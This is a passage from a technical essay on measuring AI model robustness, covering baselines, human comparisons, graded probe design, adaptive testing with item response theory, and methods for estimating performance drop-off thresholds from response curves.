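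The choice of baseline determines how much each corruption counts in the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" as the divisor, and any baseline will give a usable scale. But if the reference model makes few errors on a corruption, the divisor is small and that corruption weighs heavily, so a different reference could reverse the order of two networks. The divisor also has to stay the same across papers. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had prepared the images in slightly different ways, and it takes its AlexNet figures from an earlier paper.

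### Chance

Comparing a model's score on a probe with chance shows whether the model does better than guessing. Sassella and colleagues gave their models science questions with about four options each, first in English and then translated into Italian. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.7% to 60.0%, while Minerva-7B went from 25.4% to 26.1%. Guessing would give about 25%, so Minerva-7B's steady score doesn't show that it is robust to translation, because it had almost no room to fall.

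A relative criterion can also be meaningless if a model can meet it by guessing. Half of Model A's 98% is 49%. On a two-choice test, a model that ignored the document and guessed would score about 50% and pass at every length.

Evaluators often correct for guessing. With no lapses, the psychometric function rearranges to

F = (p − g) / (1 − g),

where p is the observed success rate, g is the guess rate and F is the success rate without the lucky guesses. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, asked people questions about pictures in two formats. With two options people got 73.6% right, and with the original two to five options, where chance is about 25%, they got 57.8%. After correction these become 47% and 44%. Nearly all of the 16-point difference came from guessing, assuming that people who didn't know the answer chose evenly among the options.

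That assumption often fails for language models, which can sometimes answer correctly without the document. Hsieh and colleagues therefore tested Yi-34B on the RULER questions with no document attached. As they added irrelevant paragraphs to the document, the model's score fell toward its no-document score. At the longest inputs, it still answered some questions correctly, but having the document helped very little.

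Beating chance is also a very low standard. With enough probes, an evaluator can show that a model scoring 27% on a four-choice test is reliably above the 25% expected from guessing, but that model would still be too inaccurate to be useful.

### Which people, and under what conditions?

A human baseline shows whether the condition is hard for everyone. If a model and people both fail on badly blurred photographs, the blur may have removed the information, but if people still succeed, the information is there and the model isn't using it. Human performance is therefore the most informative baseline for many purposes, but evaluators often report it carelessly. Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering. They found that 52 had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested, and only one paper mentioned a time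 limit.

To measure how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues collected 35,136 answers from 153 people on 960 questions. They showed each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person wanted, and gave the question either before or after the picture. Accuracy was 66.9% for people who saw the picture briefly and got the question afterwards, and 81.0% for people who got the question first and had unlimited time. Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat the first group and only 6 beat the second.

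Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition as the standard, since a model usually gets the question and the full picture together. They warn against treating it as a ceiling on human ability. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but their participants reached only 60.6%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the participants answered 96 of the questions in a two-choice format. Kang and colleagues suspect that the details were too small to make out on a screen of fixed size, and they advise researchers to allow zooming or to label such scores as limited by the display.

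Time limits matter just as much for text. According to pantheon-org's *LongBench v2*, a summary of a test with documents of 8,000 to 2 million words, human experts scored 53.7% with 15 minutes per question. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 3,750 words in that time, less than half of the shortest document. The best model scored four points higher than the experts, but the experts had to skim.

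A human baseline also depends on who takes the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. Developers should also describe the testing conditions and any important differences from the AI's version of the test. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that the reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently.

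Even a well-described group doesn't produce a single human answer. In the best viewing condition of Kang and colleagues' study, participants agreed unanimously on fewer than half of the questions. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked 117 people to answer questions from nine AI tests of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On one test, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Treating 100% as the human level on such a test means comparing the model with the person who wrote the answer key. Ying and colleagues recommend collecting answers from many people and comparing the model with the whole distribution. They limit this advice to tests of whether a model behaves like a person, and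 exclude tasks such as proving theorems, where the right answer doesn't depend on how many people get it.

### Do people and machines take the same test?

Even a study that describes its human participants fully can give them an easier or harder task than it gives the machine. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone addresses this problem by borrowing from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. For example, a baby who drops a toy may know that things fall but be unable to hold on to it. Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines should follow developmental psychologists and rule out such obstacles before concluding that an ability is missing. They can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits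 on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

The choice of probes at least partly explains one reported difference in how human and neural network accuracy declines. Researchers cut photographs down to smaller and smaller patches and found that human accuracy collapsed at a critical size, while the accuracy of neural networks declined gradually. They concluded that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways, but they used patches that people had found informative. When other researchers selected patches that suited the network, its accuracy collapsed just as suddenly.

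Firestone does accept some failures as real differences between people and networks. In one experiment, nine image networks could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. He counts this as a real difference because the shapes were simple and people and networks had the same two possible answers.

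Critics have challenged both Firestone's evidence and his framing. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people patterns that look meaningless but that networks confidently label as objects. When people had to choose from the network's own labels, they tended to pick the same ones. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* In one experiment with 48 images and 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. But chance was one image in 48, so a participant who matched the network on two images counted. Average agreement was about 10%, and by the same method of counting, people guessing blindfolded would have scored 45%. Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with four labels per image, where chance was 25%. People agreed with the network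 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% when the wrong labels also fitted the image's colours and shapes.

This is strong evidence against one of Firestone's examples, but it supports his general rule, because the result depended on which options people had.

In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) accept that unfair comparisons mean little, but point out that vision scientists often don't know which features of human vision a model should reproduce. For instance, people differ greatly in how strongly they see visual illusions, and some don't see certain illusions at all. If a network is immune to an illusion, it may have failed as a model of human vision or may merely lack a quirk of it. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest studying networks as a separate species, whose differences from people are informative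 in themselves.

The same dispute now extends to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people in experiments often get instructions and practice trials, while a model may get only the question. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers readily suspect a model's successes of being superficial but seldom ask whether its failures are. It also considers the objection that "competence" implies knowledge, which only people have. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that if researchers excuse human slips as performance errors, they need a reason to treat a model's slips differently.

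Early in its training on long inputs, Mellum2 scored about zero on RULER's question-answering tasks at 128K tokens but performed normally on retrieval. It was writing more questions in the same style instead of answering, so the scoring program marked its responses wrong. The developers attributed the score to the prompt format. A researcher who wants to know what the model can do with a long document should fix the prompt and test again, but the original score is the relevant one for a customer whose software sends prompts in that format.

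## How are graded probes built and chosen?

A response curve shows the effect of a condition only if nothing else changes from one level to the next. Testers make graded probes in four main ways. They alter an existing item step by step, generate items from a difficulty parameter, pad an item with irrelevant text, or sort existing items by a measured property. Sorting gives the most realistic probes but the least control over what else changes between levels.

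### Making the levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich damaged each ImageNet photograph at five severities. Every level contains the same photographs, with the same objects, viewpoints and right answers, so no level can look worse because it happened to get the difficult ones. However, the amount of useful information each step removes may vary unnoticed. A blur that softens the outline of a bus can erase a distant bird. The step may also differ from its intended size. In *MAME* (2025), a study in which people compared computer-generated images, the image generator did not always produce the level set by the staircase procedure, so the researchers fitted their curves to the levels it had produced.

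To generate graded items, the tester writes a procedure for making them and varies one number in it. Leibo and colleagues used Glass patterns, fields of dots in which each dot has a partner at a set offset, so that the pairs seem to trace concentric circles. The subject has to tell the pattern from a field of random dots, and adding stray dots makes the circles harder to see. A program can produce as many patterns as the tester wants, so an agent can't succeed by memorising the test. The task and format stay fixed, but changing the number may have side effects. Extra dots make the display more crowded as well as less orderly, unless the tester removes as many dots as they add.

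The wording of the question can matter too. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests that asked models whether they could see a pattern at various contrasts. The researchers ran a full set of contrasts for every combination of prompt and pattern fineness, which let them measure how much the threshold depended on the prompt.

Padding keeps the question, the answer and the relevant passage the same while the surrounding text grows, as in most of the RULER tasks. However, the passage may end up in a different part of the input, and the filler may contain something that resembles the answer. A tester can control for position by placing the passage near the beginning, middle and end at every length. Making the text read naturally where the passage meets the filler is harder.

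Sorting leaves the items as they are. For example, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, timed human experts on software and research tasks and used the times as the condition axis. The tasks resemble real work, but a ten-hour task may differ from a ten-minute one in subject and clarity as well as length. An agent's time horizon is the time humans take to complete tasks that the agent is predicted to complete in half of its attempts. In January 2026, METR reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for the original tasks, partly because the agents see poorly. If the longer tasks in a set also relied more on vision, success would fall along the axis partly for that reason. Sorting by a difficulty rating, such as a rubric score, carries the same risk.

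### Natural lengths and a change of task

Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, argue for testing models on texts at their natural length rather than cutting or padding them. They argue that cutting a document may remove information the model needs, while padding adds tokens that may disturb its attention. Either can also change what the text means. They therefore tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model that accepts 128K tokens, on 1,000 reading-comprehension items at their original lengths. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

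The average F1 fell from 0.556 at 40% of the maximum length to 0.302 at 50%. Five detection methods placed the start of the drop between 41.8% and 45.0%. Wang and colleagues took the median, 43.2% or about 55,000 tokens, as the model's critical threshold and advise users to stay below 40%.

Half of the items came from SQuAD, whose questions are about short passages, and half from NarrativeQA, whose questions are about whole stories. According to Wang and colleagues, the SQuAD items cover 5 to 10% of the maximum length and the NarrativeQA items 20 to 95%, so no length has items from both. If the model does worse on the long items, the reason could be that they are longer or that questions about a whole story are harder than questions about a short passage. A larger sample wouldn't separate these explanations, because length and dataset would still change together.

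Wang and colleagues mixed the datasets because NarrativeQA had only 12 items in the shortest fifth of the range and SQuAD had none above a tenth of it. But with the SQuAD items included, the short end of the curve isn't comparable with the rest, and those items may also be in the wrong place on it. The paper places them at 5 to 10% of the maximum length. The average SQuAD passage has 700 characters, which Wang and colleagues count as 1K tokens, and they note in their appendix that this is less than 1% of the maximum.

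The change of dataset doesn't explain the reported drop, because 40% and 50% both lie within NarrativeQA's range. The study is therefore some evidence that Qwen2.5-7B gets worse at answering questions about stories beyond roughly 50,000 to 65,000 tokens. It is weaker evidence that length is the cause, because NarrativeQA contains both film scripts and books. Books tend to be longer, so the kind of text may also change as length increases.

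Before looking for a threshold, Wang and colleagues discarded every answer with an F1 of exactly 0 or 1, reasoning that zeros can be invalid outputs and perfect matches may not reflect the true pattern. Their scoring gives a 1 to any answer that contains the reference answer, so this step removed the clearest successes along with the clearest failures. If the share of fully correct answers fell from 80% to 20%, the remaining data might show no drop.

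Four of the detection methods also looked for a peak only between 30% and 60% of the maximum length, and the fifth only between 35% and 55%, so none of them could have found a threshold at 20% or 80%. The five estimates agree more closely than would be guaranteed by the search ranges alone, but four of the methods share the same filtering steps, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

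A tester could separate the effect of length from that of task by making the two datasets overlap in length. Embedding SQuAD passages in longer text would let the tester ask both kinds of question at 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the maximum. If scores on both fell at the same length, length would be the more likely cause. The padding could introduce the distortions that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid, but only in the SQuAD items, so neither padding nor a change in the type of story would easily explain a drop in both.

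### Range, spacing and number

The range of difficulty has to include levels the model handles well and levels at which it fails. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI reported. In a March analysis, METR (2026) noted that none of its roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so it had no data for the upper part of that interval. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

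If nearly all the probes are too hard, scores stay close to the guess rate, and a model that is about to master the task scores about the same as one that is nowhere near mastering it. Some very easy probes are worth including because they measure the baseline and the lapse rate. They also affect the fit, and METR found its fitted curves very sensitive to how well models do on the easiest tasks, much as Wichmann and Hill found with human lapses.

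Testers often space levels by a constant ratio. Model A's document lengths double at each step, from 4K to 128K tokens. Six equally spaced lengths over the same range would be about 25K apart, with only one below 28K, so the test would give little information about a model that fails at 10K. METR's tasks run from one second to more than 20 hours, a range of about 16 doublings. With one-hour steps, every task shorter than an hour would fall into the first step. Constant ratios make most sense when going from 4K to 8K matters about as much as going from 64K to 128K. They also leave wide gaps between levels at the top of the range, where a single step covers 64K tokens.

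The number of probes determines how precisely the tester knows the success rate at each level. With n independent probes and a success rate p, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n].

When a model gets 85% of probes correct, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points with 25 probes, 3.6 with 100 and 1.8 with 400, so halving the error takes four times as many probes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which it was measuring models in 2025. At 50% correct, the standard error on 14 tasks is 13 percentage points. METR estimates that the limited set of tasks often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

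The formula overstates precision when probes are related. *Enough is enough* explains that precision grows in proportion to the number of questions only if the model's ability is all that links its answers, which isn't true of real data. For example, a model that misreads a contract may get several questions about it wrong. Asking one question about each of twenty contracts therefore reveals more about the model's ability than asking twenty questions about one contract.

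### Psychlab's staircase

A staircase chooses each level from the subject's earlier answers. Leibo and colleagues adapted it for UNREAL, a game-playing agent that learns by trial and error from rewards. UNREAL doesn't understand language, so nobody can explain the task to it, and it has to learn while the staircase is running. If c is the current difficulty level, the procedure works like this:

1. Each trial has an equal chance of being at level c, at level c + 1, or at a level drawn at random from 1 to c.
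2. After a set number of trials at level c + 1, the program raises c by one if the agent got at least 75% of them right.
3. After a set number of trials at level c, the program lowers c by one if the agent got fewer than 50% right.
4. After three minutes of game time, a new episode begins at the easiest level.

Suppose c is 4 and the agent gets 80% right at level 5. The program raises c to 5. If the agent then scores 70% at level 5 and 60% at level 6, c stays at 5. If its score at level 5 later drops to 45%, c returns to 4.

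Basing each decision on more trials makes it less likely that an agent passes by guessing. On a two-choice task, an agent that only guesses has a 31% chance of getting at least three out of four right, but a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20.

The staircases that Levitt described keep most trials near one success rate. Psychlab's version also spends a third of its trials on levels from 1 to c, which measures the easy part of the response curve and stops the agent from forgetting what it has learned. An untrained agent answers at random, so it mostly sees the easiest trials. It gets harder ones as it improves, so the staircase also serves as a curriculum. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the agent has practised least on the hardest levels and its curve may partly reflect that lack of practice.

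The test of visual acuity used the C-shaped figures described earlier. UNREAL sees the screen at 84 × 84 pixels. A human observer did better than UNREAL at that resolution, and much better at 640 × 640. The 84 × 84 image therefore contained information that the agent wasn't using. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the network may lose this information when it shrinks the image between layers. One observer is enough to show that the information was there, but this one was an expert and one of the paper's authors, so the comparison doesn't show how well people in general would do.

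The result led Leibo and colleagues to improve the agent, UNREAL. Further tests showed that it learned faster about large targets than small ones, so they rendered the scene at 168 × 168 pixels and reduced it to 84 × 84 by keeping more pixels from the centre than from the edges, roughly as the human eye does. Objects the agent looked at directly then filled more of its input, and its scores rose on all eight levels of a laser-tag game.

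### Choosing questions by expected information

Most language-model benchmarks have no condition axis for a staircase to climb. Researchers instead choose individual questions with item response theory, the statistical method behind many computerised exams. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)]),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Researchers estimate a and b from the answers of models they have already tested. The information that a question is expected to give about θ is

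I = a² p(1 − p).

In the two-parameter logistic model, a question gives a²p(1 − p) units of information about an AI model's ability, where p is the probability that the AI model answers correctly and a measures how sharply p rises with ability. For a given a, information is largest when p is 0.5. With a = 1, a question gives 0.25 units at p = 0.5 but only 0.0196 at p = 0.98, so about 13 of the easier questions are needed to match one of the harder ones. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. At p = 0.5, a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 questions with a = 1, or 25 with a = 2.

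In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe an adaptive testing procedure called ATLAS. It first assumes the model has average ability and asks a question of matching difficulty. After each answer, it updates its ability estimate and picks at random from the five most informative remaining questions, to avoid relying too heavily on a few. It asks at least 30 questions, then stops when the standard error of the estimate is small enough or when it reaches 500 questions.

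On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, ATLAS used an average of 41 out of 5,600 questions. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole set by an average of 0.157, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. A random sample of 100 questions gave an error of 0.240. When Li and colleagues converted the estimates to plain accuracy, the errors were 2.0 percentage points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random sample. For someone who only wants to know the percentage correct, ATLAS saves about 60 questions compared with the random sample, far fewer than the more than 5,500 it saves compared with the whole set.

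Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, separated the benefit of choosing questions from the benefit of the scoring method. They tested six models at many stages of training and used each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that measures the same ability. The average errors, in ranks, were:

| Method | 10 questions | 50 | 100 | 500 |
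|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, ability estimate | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Chosen questions, ability estimate | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

With ten questions, estimating ability reduces the error by 5.9 ranks, and choosing the questions reduces it by another 4.0. With 500, choosing the questions makes almost no difference to this error. Choosing them also makes the results steadier from one stage of training to the next. With 100 questions, the measure of fluctuation was 19.8 for plain accuracy, 17.8 for ability estimates from random questions and 6.1 when the questions were chosen.

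Adaptive choice also picked fewer mislabelled questions, averaging 0.01 per 100-question sample from MMLU, against 0.75 for random choice. The number of questions needed for a given precision rose from about 20 early in one model's training to more than 80 midway through.

The cost of running each question can matter as much as the number of questions. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) found that an average question from one reasoning task cost 60 times as much to run as one from an MMLU subject. Its method estimated several abilities per model instead of one, and after 16 questions it predicted scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below seven percentage points. Choosing questions by their expected information per unit of expected cost cut the tokens needed for that precision from 141,000 to 22,000.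 When questions were chosen in advance, however, a simple regression did better once it had 1,024 of them. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which are the most expensive to test.

All these methods depend on earlier models to determine which questions are hard, so they are less reliable for new and stronger models. Hofmann and colleagues explain that questions no earlier model has solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't distinguish among them. When Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones, its error on a set of science questions rose from 0.084 to 0.126 for estimates of ability and from 3.2 to 4.4 points for estimates of accuracy.

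*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found a sharper decline. The study compared 11 ways of estimating a full benchmark score from 50 questions, on 19 benchmarks. For models similar to those already tested, choosing questions at random and fitting a regression cut the error by 37% compared with a plain average. This approach also beat most methods that select questions carefully. For models stronger than any in the calibration set, no existing method consistently beat the plain average, and the paper's own correction beat it only modestly. The methods used the same questions for every model, so the study doesn't test adaptive choice. It suggests, though, that much of the saving comes from knowing how similar models behave.

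Some prediction is still possible for new models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes predicting the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models using only results from older models and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Each known score covered a whole benchmark, though, so obtaining it may have required hundreds of questions.

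### Adaptive testing or a fixed grid?

Human subjects answer one question at a time and get tired, so halving the number of trials is valuable. A language model doesn't tire and can answer hundreds of separate queries at once. An adaptive test, such as a staircase, has to wait for each answer before choosing the next probe. If each answer takes 30 seconds, a 60-trial staircase takes half an hour, while a grid of 600 probes sent in parallel could finish in about 30 seconds. If every probe costs the same, the grid costs ten times as much as the staircase.

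A fixed grid also shows the whole curve, including any dip that a staircase would miss, and users with different needs can apply their own criteria to the same data. Every model gets the same probes, so a tester can compare models question by question. Adaptive methods tend to concentrate on levels where the model has about an even chance of answering correctly. Someone who needs 95% accuracy would then have to infer the curve near 95% from an assumed shape, when a few hundred easier probes could measure it directly.

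Adaptive choice makes more sense when each probe takes a lot of time or compute, as with agent tasks that run for hours or very long documents. Model A's grid of 100 questions at each of six lengths uses 25.2 million input tokens, just over half of them at 128K. A tester could instead start with 20 questions at each length, then ask 50 at each of five lengths from 32K to 64K. The two rounds together use 16.7 million tokens and split the bracket between 32K and 64K into four narrower ones. Questions within a round can still run in parallel. The second round should include 32K and 64K again because, with only 20 questions per length, chance could put the first bracket in the wrong place.

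On a condition axis like this one, an adaptive test also doesn't need earlier models for calibration, because it can use the level in place of each question's estimated difficulty. It is still uncertain how much questions at the same level differ in difficulty.

Adaptive testing becomes more useful as the number of conditions grows. Six levels on each of three axes make 216 combinations, which would take 21,600 probes at 100 per combination. Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun (2024), in *NEST*, developed an adaptive method for human vision experiments with several axes. A small neural network estimates the response surface without assuming its shape, and the program picks the next stimulus where the surface is steep or uncertain, or where it has tested little. Early versions kept choosing stimuli at the edges of the range, where the estimate was uncertain but testing there revealed little about the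 rest of the range. Bruin and colleagues fixed this by also estimating how much each possible answer would change the estimated surface as a whole.

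## How is a drop-off point read from the responses?

The tester must turn the success counts at each level into a drop-off point. The usual methods make different assumptions, so they can give different answers from the same counts. Out of 100 questions at each length, Model A, the invented language model, got 98 right at 4K tokens, 97 at 8K, 95 at 16K, 88 at 32K, 70 at 64K and 42 at 128K. Suppose a user wants at least 85 right answers in 100.

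### Brackets and interpolation

The most cautious answer is the bracket, which for Model A is 32K to 64K. The only assumption is that performance doesn't recover at a longer length. Measured scores sometimes do recover, if only by chance, so the tester needs a rule for handling dips.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, give a rule for bracketing the drop-off point. They tested 12 language models on engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the stated load or speed exceeded the limit by 0.01% to 30%, so the beam would collapse or the disk would burst, and the correct response was "cannot solve". The upper end of a model's bracket is the smallest excess at which the model rejected at least half of the impossible designs and also did so at every larger excess. The lower end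 is the next smaller excess tested.

On one set of beams, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejected none of six impossible designs at 0.03% and all six at 0.1%. Yang and Wang also fitted a smooth curve to these answers, but it could not locate the drop-off point more precisely, because every location between the two levels fitted equally well. The curve's fitted width shrank to the smallest value they allowed. Only probes between 0.03% and 0.1% could narrow the range.

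Some brackets are based on very little evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5's bracket for beams, 1% to 3%, depends on two rejections out of four at each of the three larger levels. With one fewer rejection at 30%, the model would have had no bracket.

To get a single number, the tester can draw a straight line between the two ends of the bracket. Model A falls 18 points between 32K and 64K, and 85 is 3 points down, or a sixth of the way. If length is on a log scale, a sixth of a doubling from 32K is

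32K × 2^(1/6) ≈ 36K tokens.

On a linear scale, the drop-off point would be 37K. If the criterion is 85% of Model A's own 4K score, or 83.3 correct answers, the drop-off point on the log scale is 38K. Interpolation is easy to check by hand, but it ignores four of the six scores and treats the other two as exact.

### Logistic curves and careless errors

A fitted curve uses all the scores. The simplest common choice is the logistic curve, which for Model A is

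p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(4.77 − 1.00d)]),

where d is the number of doublings from 4K. Setting p to 0.85 gives d = 3.05, or about 33K tokens. This version has no lapse rate, so the curve approaches 100% on short documents. If the tester instead caps the curve at 98%, to allow for 2% careless errors, the threshold moves to 38K.

| Right out of 100 | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Threshold for 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
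| Model A's scores | 98 | 97 | 95 | 88 | 70 | 42 | 36K (interpolated) |
| Logistic, no lapses | 99.2 | 97.8 | 94.1 | 85.6 | 68.7 | 44.7 | 33K |
| Logistic, 2% lapses | 97.7 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 70.4 | 41.7 | 38K |

The second curve follows the scores more closely, but with 100 questions per length both are within sampling error of every score.

The lapse rate matters because maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a curve for failures it treats as very unlikely. Each answer lowers the log-likelihood by −ln(q), where q is the probability that the curve gave to that answer. If the curve gives an easy probe a 99.99% chance of success and the model fails it, the reduction is −ln(0.0001), or 9.2. If the curve allows for 2% lapses, the chance of success is 0.98 × 0.9999, the chance of failure is about 2%, and the reduction is only 3.9. The larger penalty is why a few careless errors flatten a curve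 fitted without the allowance, as Wichmann and Hill found. Model A's curve is about a quarter steeper with the allowance than without it.

Allowing for lapses raises the penalty for each success on an easy probe from almost zero to 0.02 units. For 100 easy probes with one failure, the total penalty is 5.9 units with the allowance and 9.2 without it. With no failures, it is 2.0 with the allowance and 0.01 without it. The tester should therefore estimate the lapse rate from the data, within limits.

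Researchers who test people set different limits on the lapse rate. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* caps it at 1%, while Wichmann and Hill allowed up to 6%. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* allows 10%, partly because elderly subjects may be less attentive. There is no comparable convention for AI models. A wrong answer key can also produce failures that look just like lapses.

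Failures at the easiest level tested aren't necessarily lapses either. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they remain however easy the stimulus becomes. Model A's two errors at 4K might disappear at 1K, so a tester could add probes at 1K and 2K to check whether the curve has levelled off.

When a two-parameter logistic curve is fitted, scores at one end of the range also affect the curve at the other end. If Model A had got 60 questions right at 128K instead of 42, with every other score unchanged, its fitted 97% threshold would fall from 9.8K to 7.8K tokens. Better answers on the longest documents would make the model look less reliable on short ones. METR warns of the same effect in its time horizons, where improvement on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

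### When the curve has the wrong shape

The logistic curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily along the axis. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested that assumption on METR's data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the log of human time, they fitted a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can level off but never reverse. Difficulty rose roughly steadily except among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose and the logistic curve still assumes a steady increase.

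The spline predicted success on held-out tasks better than the logistic curve did, according to all 12 scores. The estimates changed most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's published 95% intervals. Those intervals accounted for variation in the sample of tasks but not in the shape of the curve.

Isotonic regression makes an even weaker assumption, that success rates never rise as the task gets harder. It finds the sequence of rates closest to the data that meets this condition. If Model A had scored 94 at 8K and 96 at 16K, isotonic regression would have replaced both with 95. Its actual scores already fall at every step, so the method doesn't change them and the threshold stays between 32K and 64K. The method can't produce a misleading S-shape, but estimating success at lengths between the tested ones requires a further assumption.

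Change-point methods look for the place where behaviour shifts, so they don't need a criterion. The simplest version splits the levels into an easy group and a hard group, gives each group one success rate, and picks the split that fits best. For Model A, the best split is again between 32K and 64K, with average scores of 94.5 and 56. But the method assumes that there is a shift. If the scores fell steadily from 95 to 45 in steps of 10, it would still place a shift in the middle of the tested range, and testing longer documents could move it.

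In their study of Qwen2.5-7B, Wang and colleagues count a fall of more than 30% as cliff-like. Model A's fall from 70 to 42 correct answers is a 40% drop, so it would also qualify, although a smooth logistic curve fits its scores well. A percentage threshold doesn't distinguish a cliff from a steep slope unless the levels are close together.

### Half of the starting accuracy, or the area under the curve?

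Nicholson faced these choices when testing systems for pedestrian re-identification, which match a new picture of a person to earlier pictures of the same person. A self-driving car can use such a system to keep track of someone who walks behind a van. Nicholson (2020), in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models*, covered, cropped, shifted or blurred the new picture by increasing amounts and recorded how often the top match was correct. The fitted curve was

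y = c / (1 + exp[−k(x − x₀)]) + y₀,

where y is accuracy, x is the strength of the damage, c is the height of the curve, k is its steepness (negative for a falling curve) and y₀ is its floor. Nicholson fitted it by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between the curve and the scores, and used the midpoint x₀ as the threshold. At that point, Nicholson explains, the model has half of its unperturbed accuracy. Strictly, this is true only if the floor is near zero and the curve is nearly flat where the damage begins.

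Earlier work on object recognition used the area under the response curve instead of the midpoint. Nicholson rejected the area because blur has no natural maximum, so the result depends on the highest blur level the experimenter tests. Adding levels at which every model scores near zero would change the area but should hardly move the midpoint.

The invented models show how much the axis's range and spacing can matter. If area is expressed as an average height over the log-length axis from 4K to 128K, Model A gets 84.0 and Model B gets 81.8. If the test stops at 64K, Model A's lead grows from 2 points to 7. On a linear axis over the full range, where half of the range lies above 66K, Model B leads by 77.3 to 70.4. An area can still be useful when the range and spacing match the conditions a user expects, but it is then a weighted average score, with the same weaknesses.

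Nicholson's midpoint, like any relative criterion, can make a model with low initial accuracy look robust. A ResNet-50 network trained only to recognise everyday objects looked very robust because its accuracy started low and could not fall far. Nicholson therefore advises reading the threshold together with the unperturbed accuracy.

Used that way, the curves showed that AlignedReID, a system designed to cope with badly framed pictures, had a lower threshold for cropping than a more ordinary ResNet-50 system on two of the three datasets. On the third, which came from car-mounted cameras, two versions of a system called OSNet started ahead of both but fell behind once cropping had removed between 10% and 20% of the picture. Accuracy on intact pictures alone would not have shown this reversal.

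### How uncertain is the threshold?

Model A's 70 right answers out of 100 at 64K are compatible with a true success rate of about 60% to 78%, based on the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for a proportion. For its 88 right answers at 32K, the interval is 80% to 93%, so the true rate there could be below 85% and the threshold could be shorter than 32K. A bracket isn't a confidence interval, as Yang and Wang point out. Even Fable 5.1's step from none of six to all six is less certain than it looks, because the Wilson intervals are 0% to 39% and 61% to 100%.

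The slope determines how much an error in the success rate moves the threshold. Model A loses 18 points per doubling near its threshold, so an error of 3 points moves the threshold by a sixth of a doubling, or about 12%. Model B loses only 4 points per doubling, so the same error moves its threshold (13K, interpolated for 85 right answers) by three-quarters of a doubling, or about 70%.

For a fitted curve, testers usually estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. For Model A, it would work like this:

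1. At each length, draw 100 answers at random from the 100 observed answers, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Fit the curve to the new sample and record its threshold.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the thresholds.

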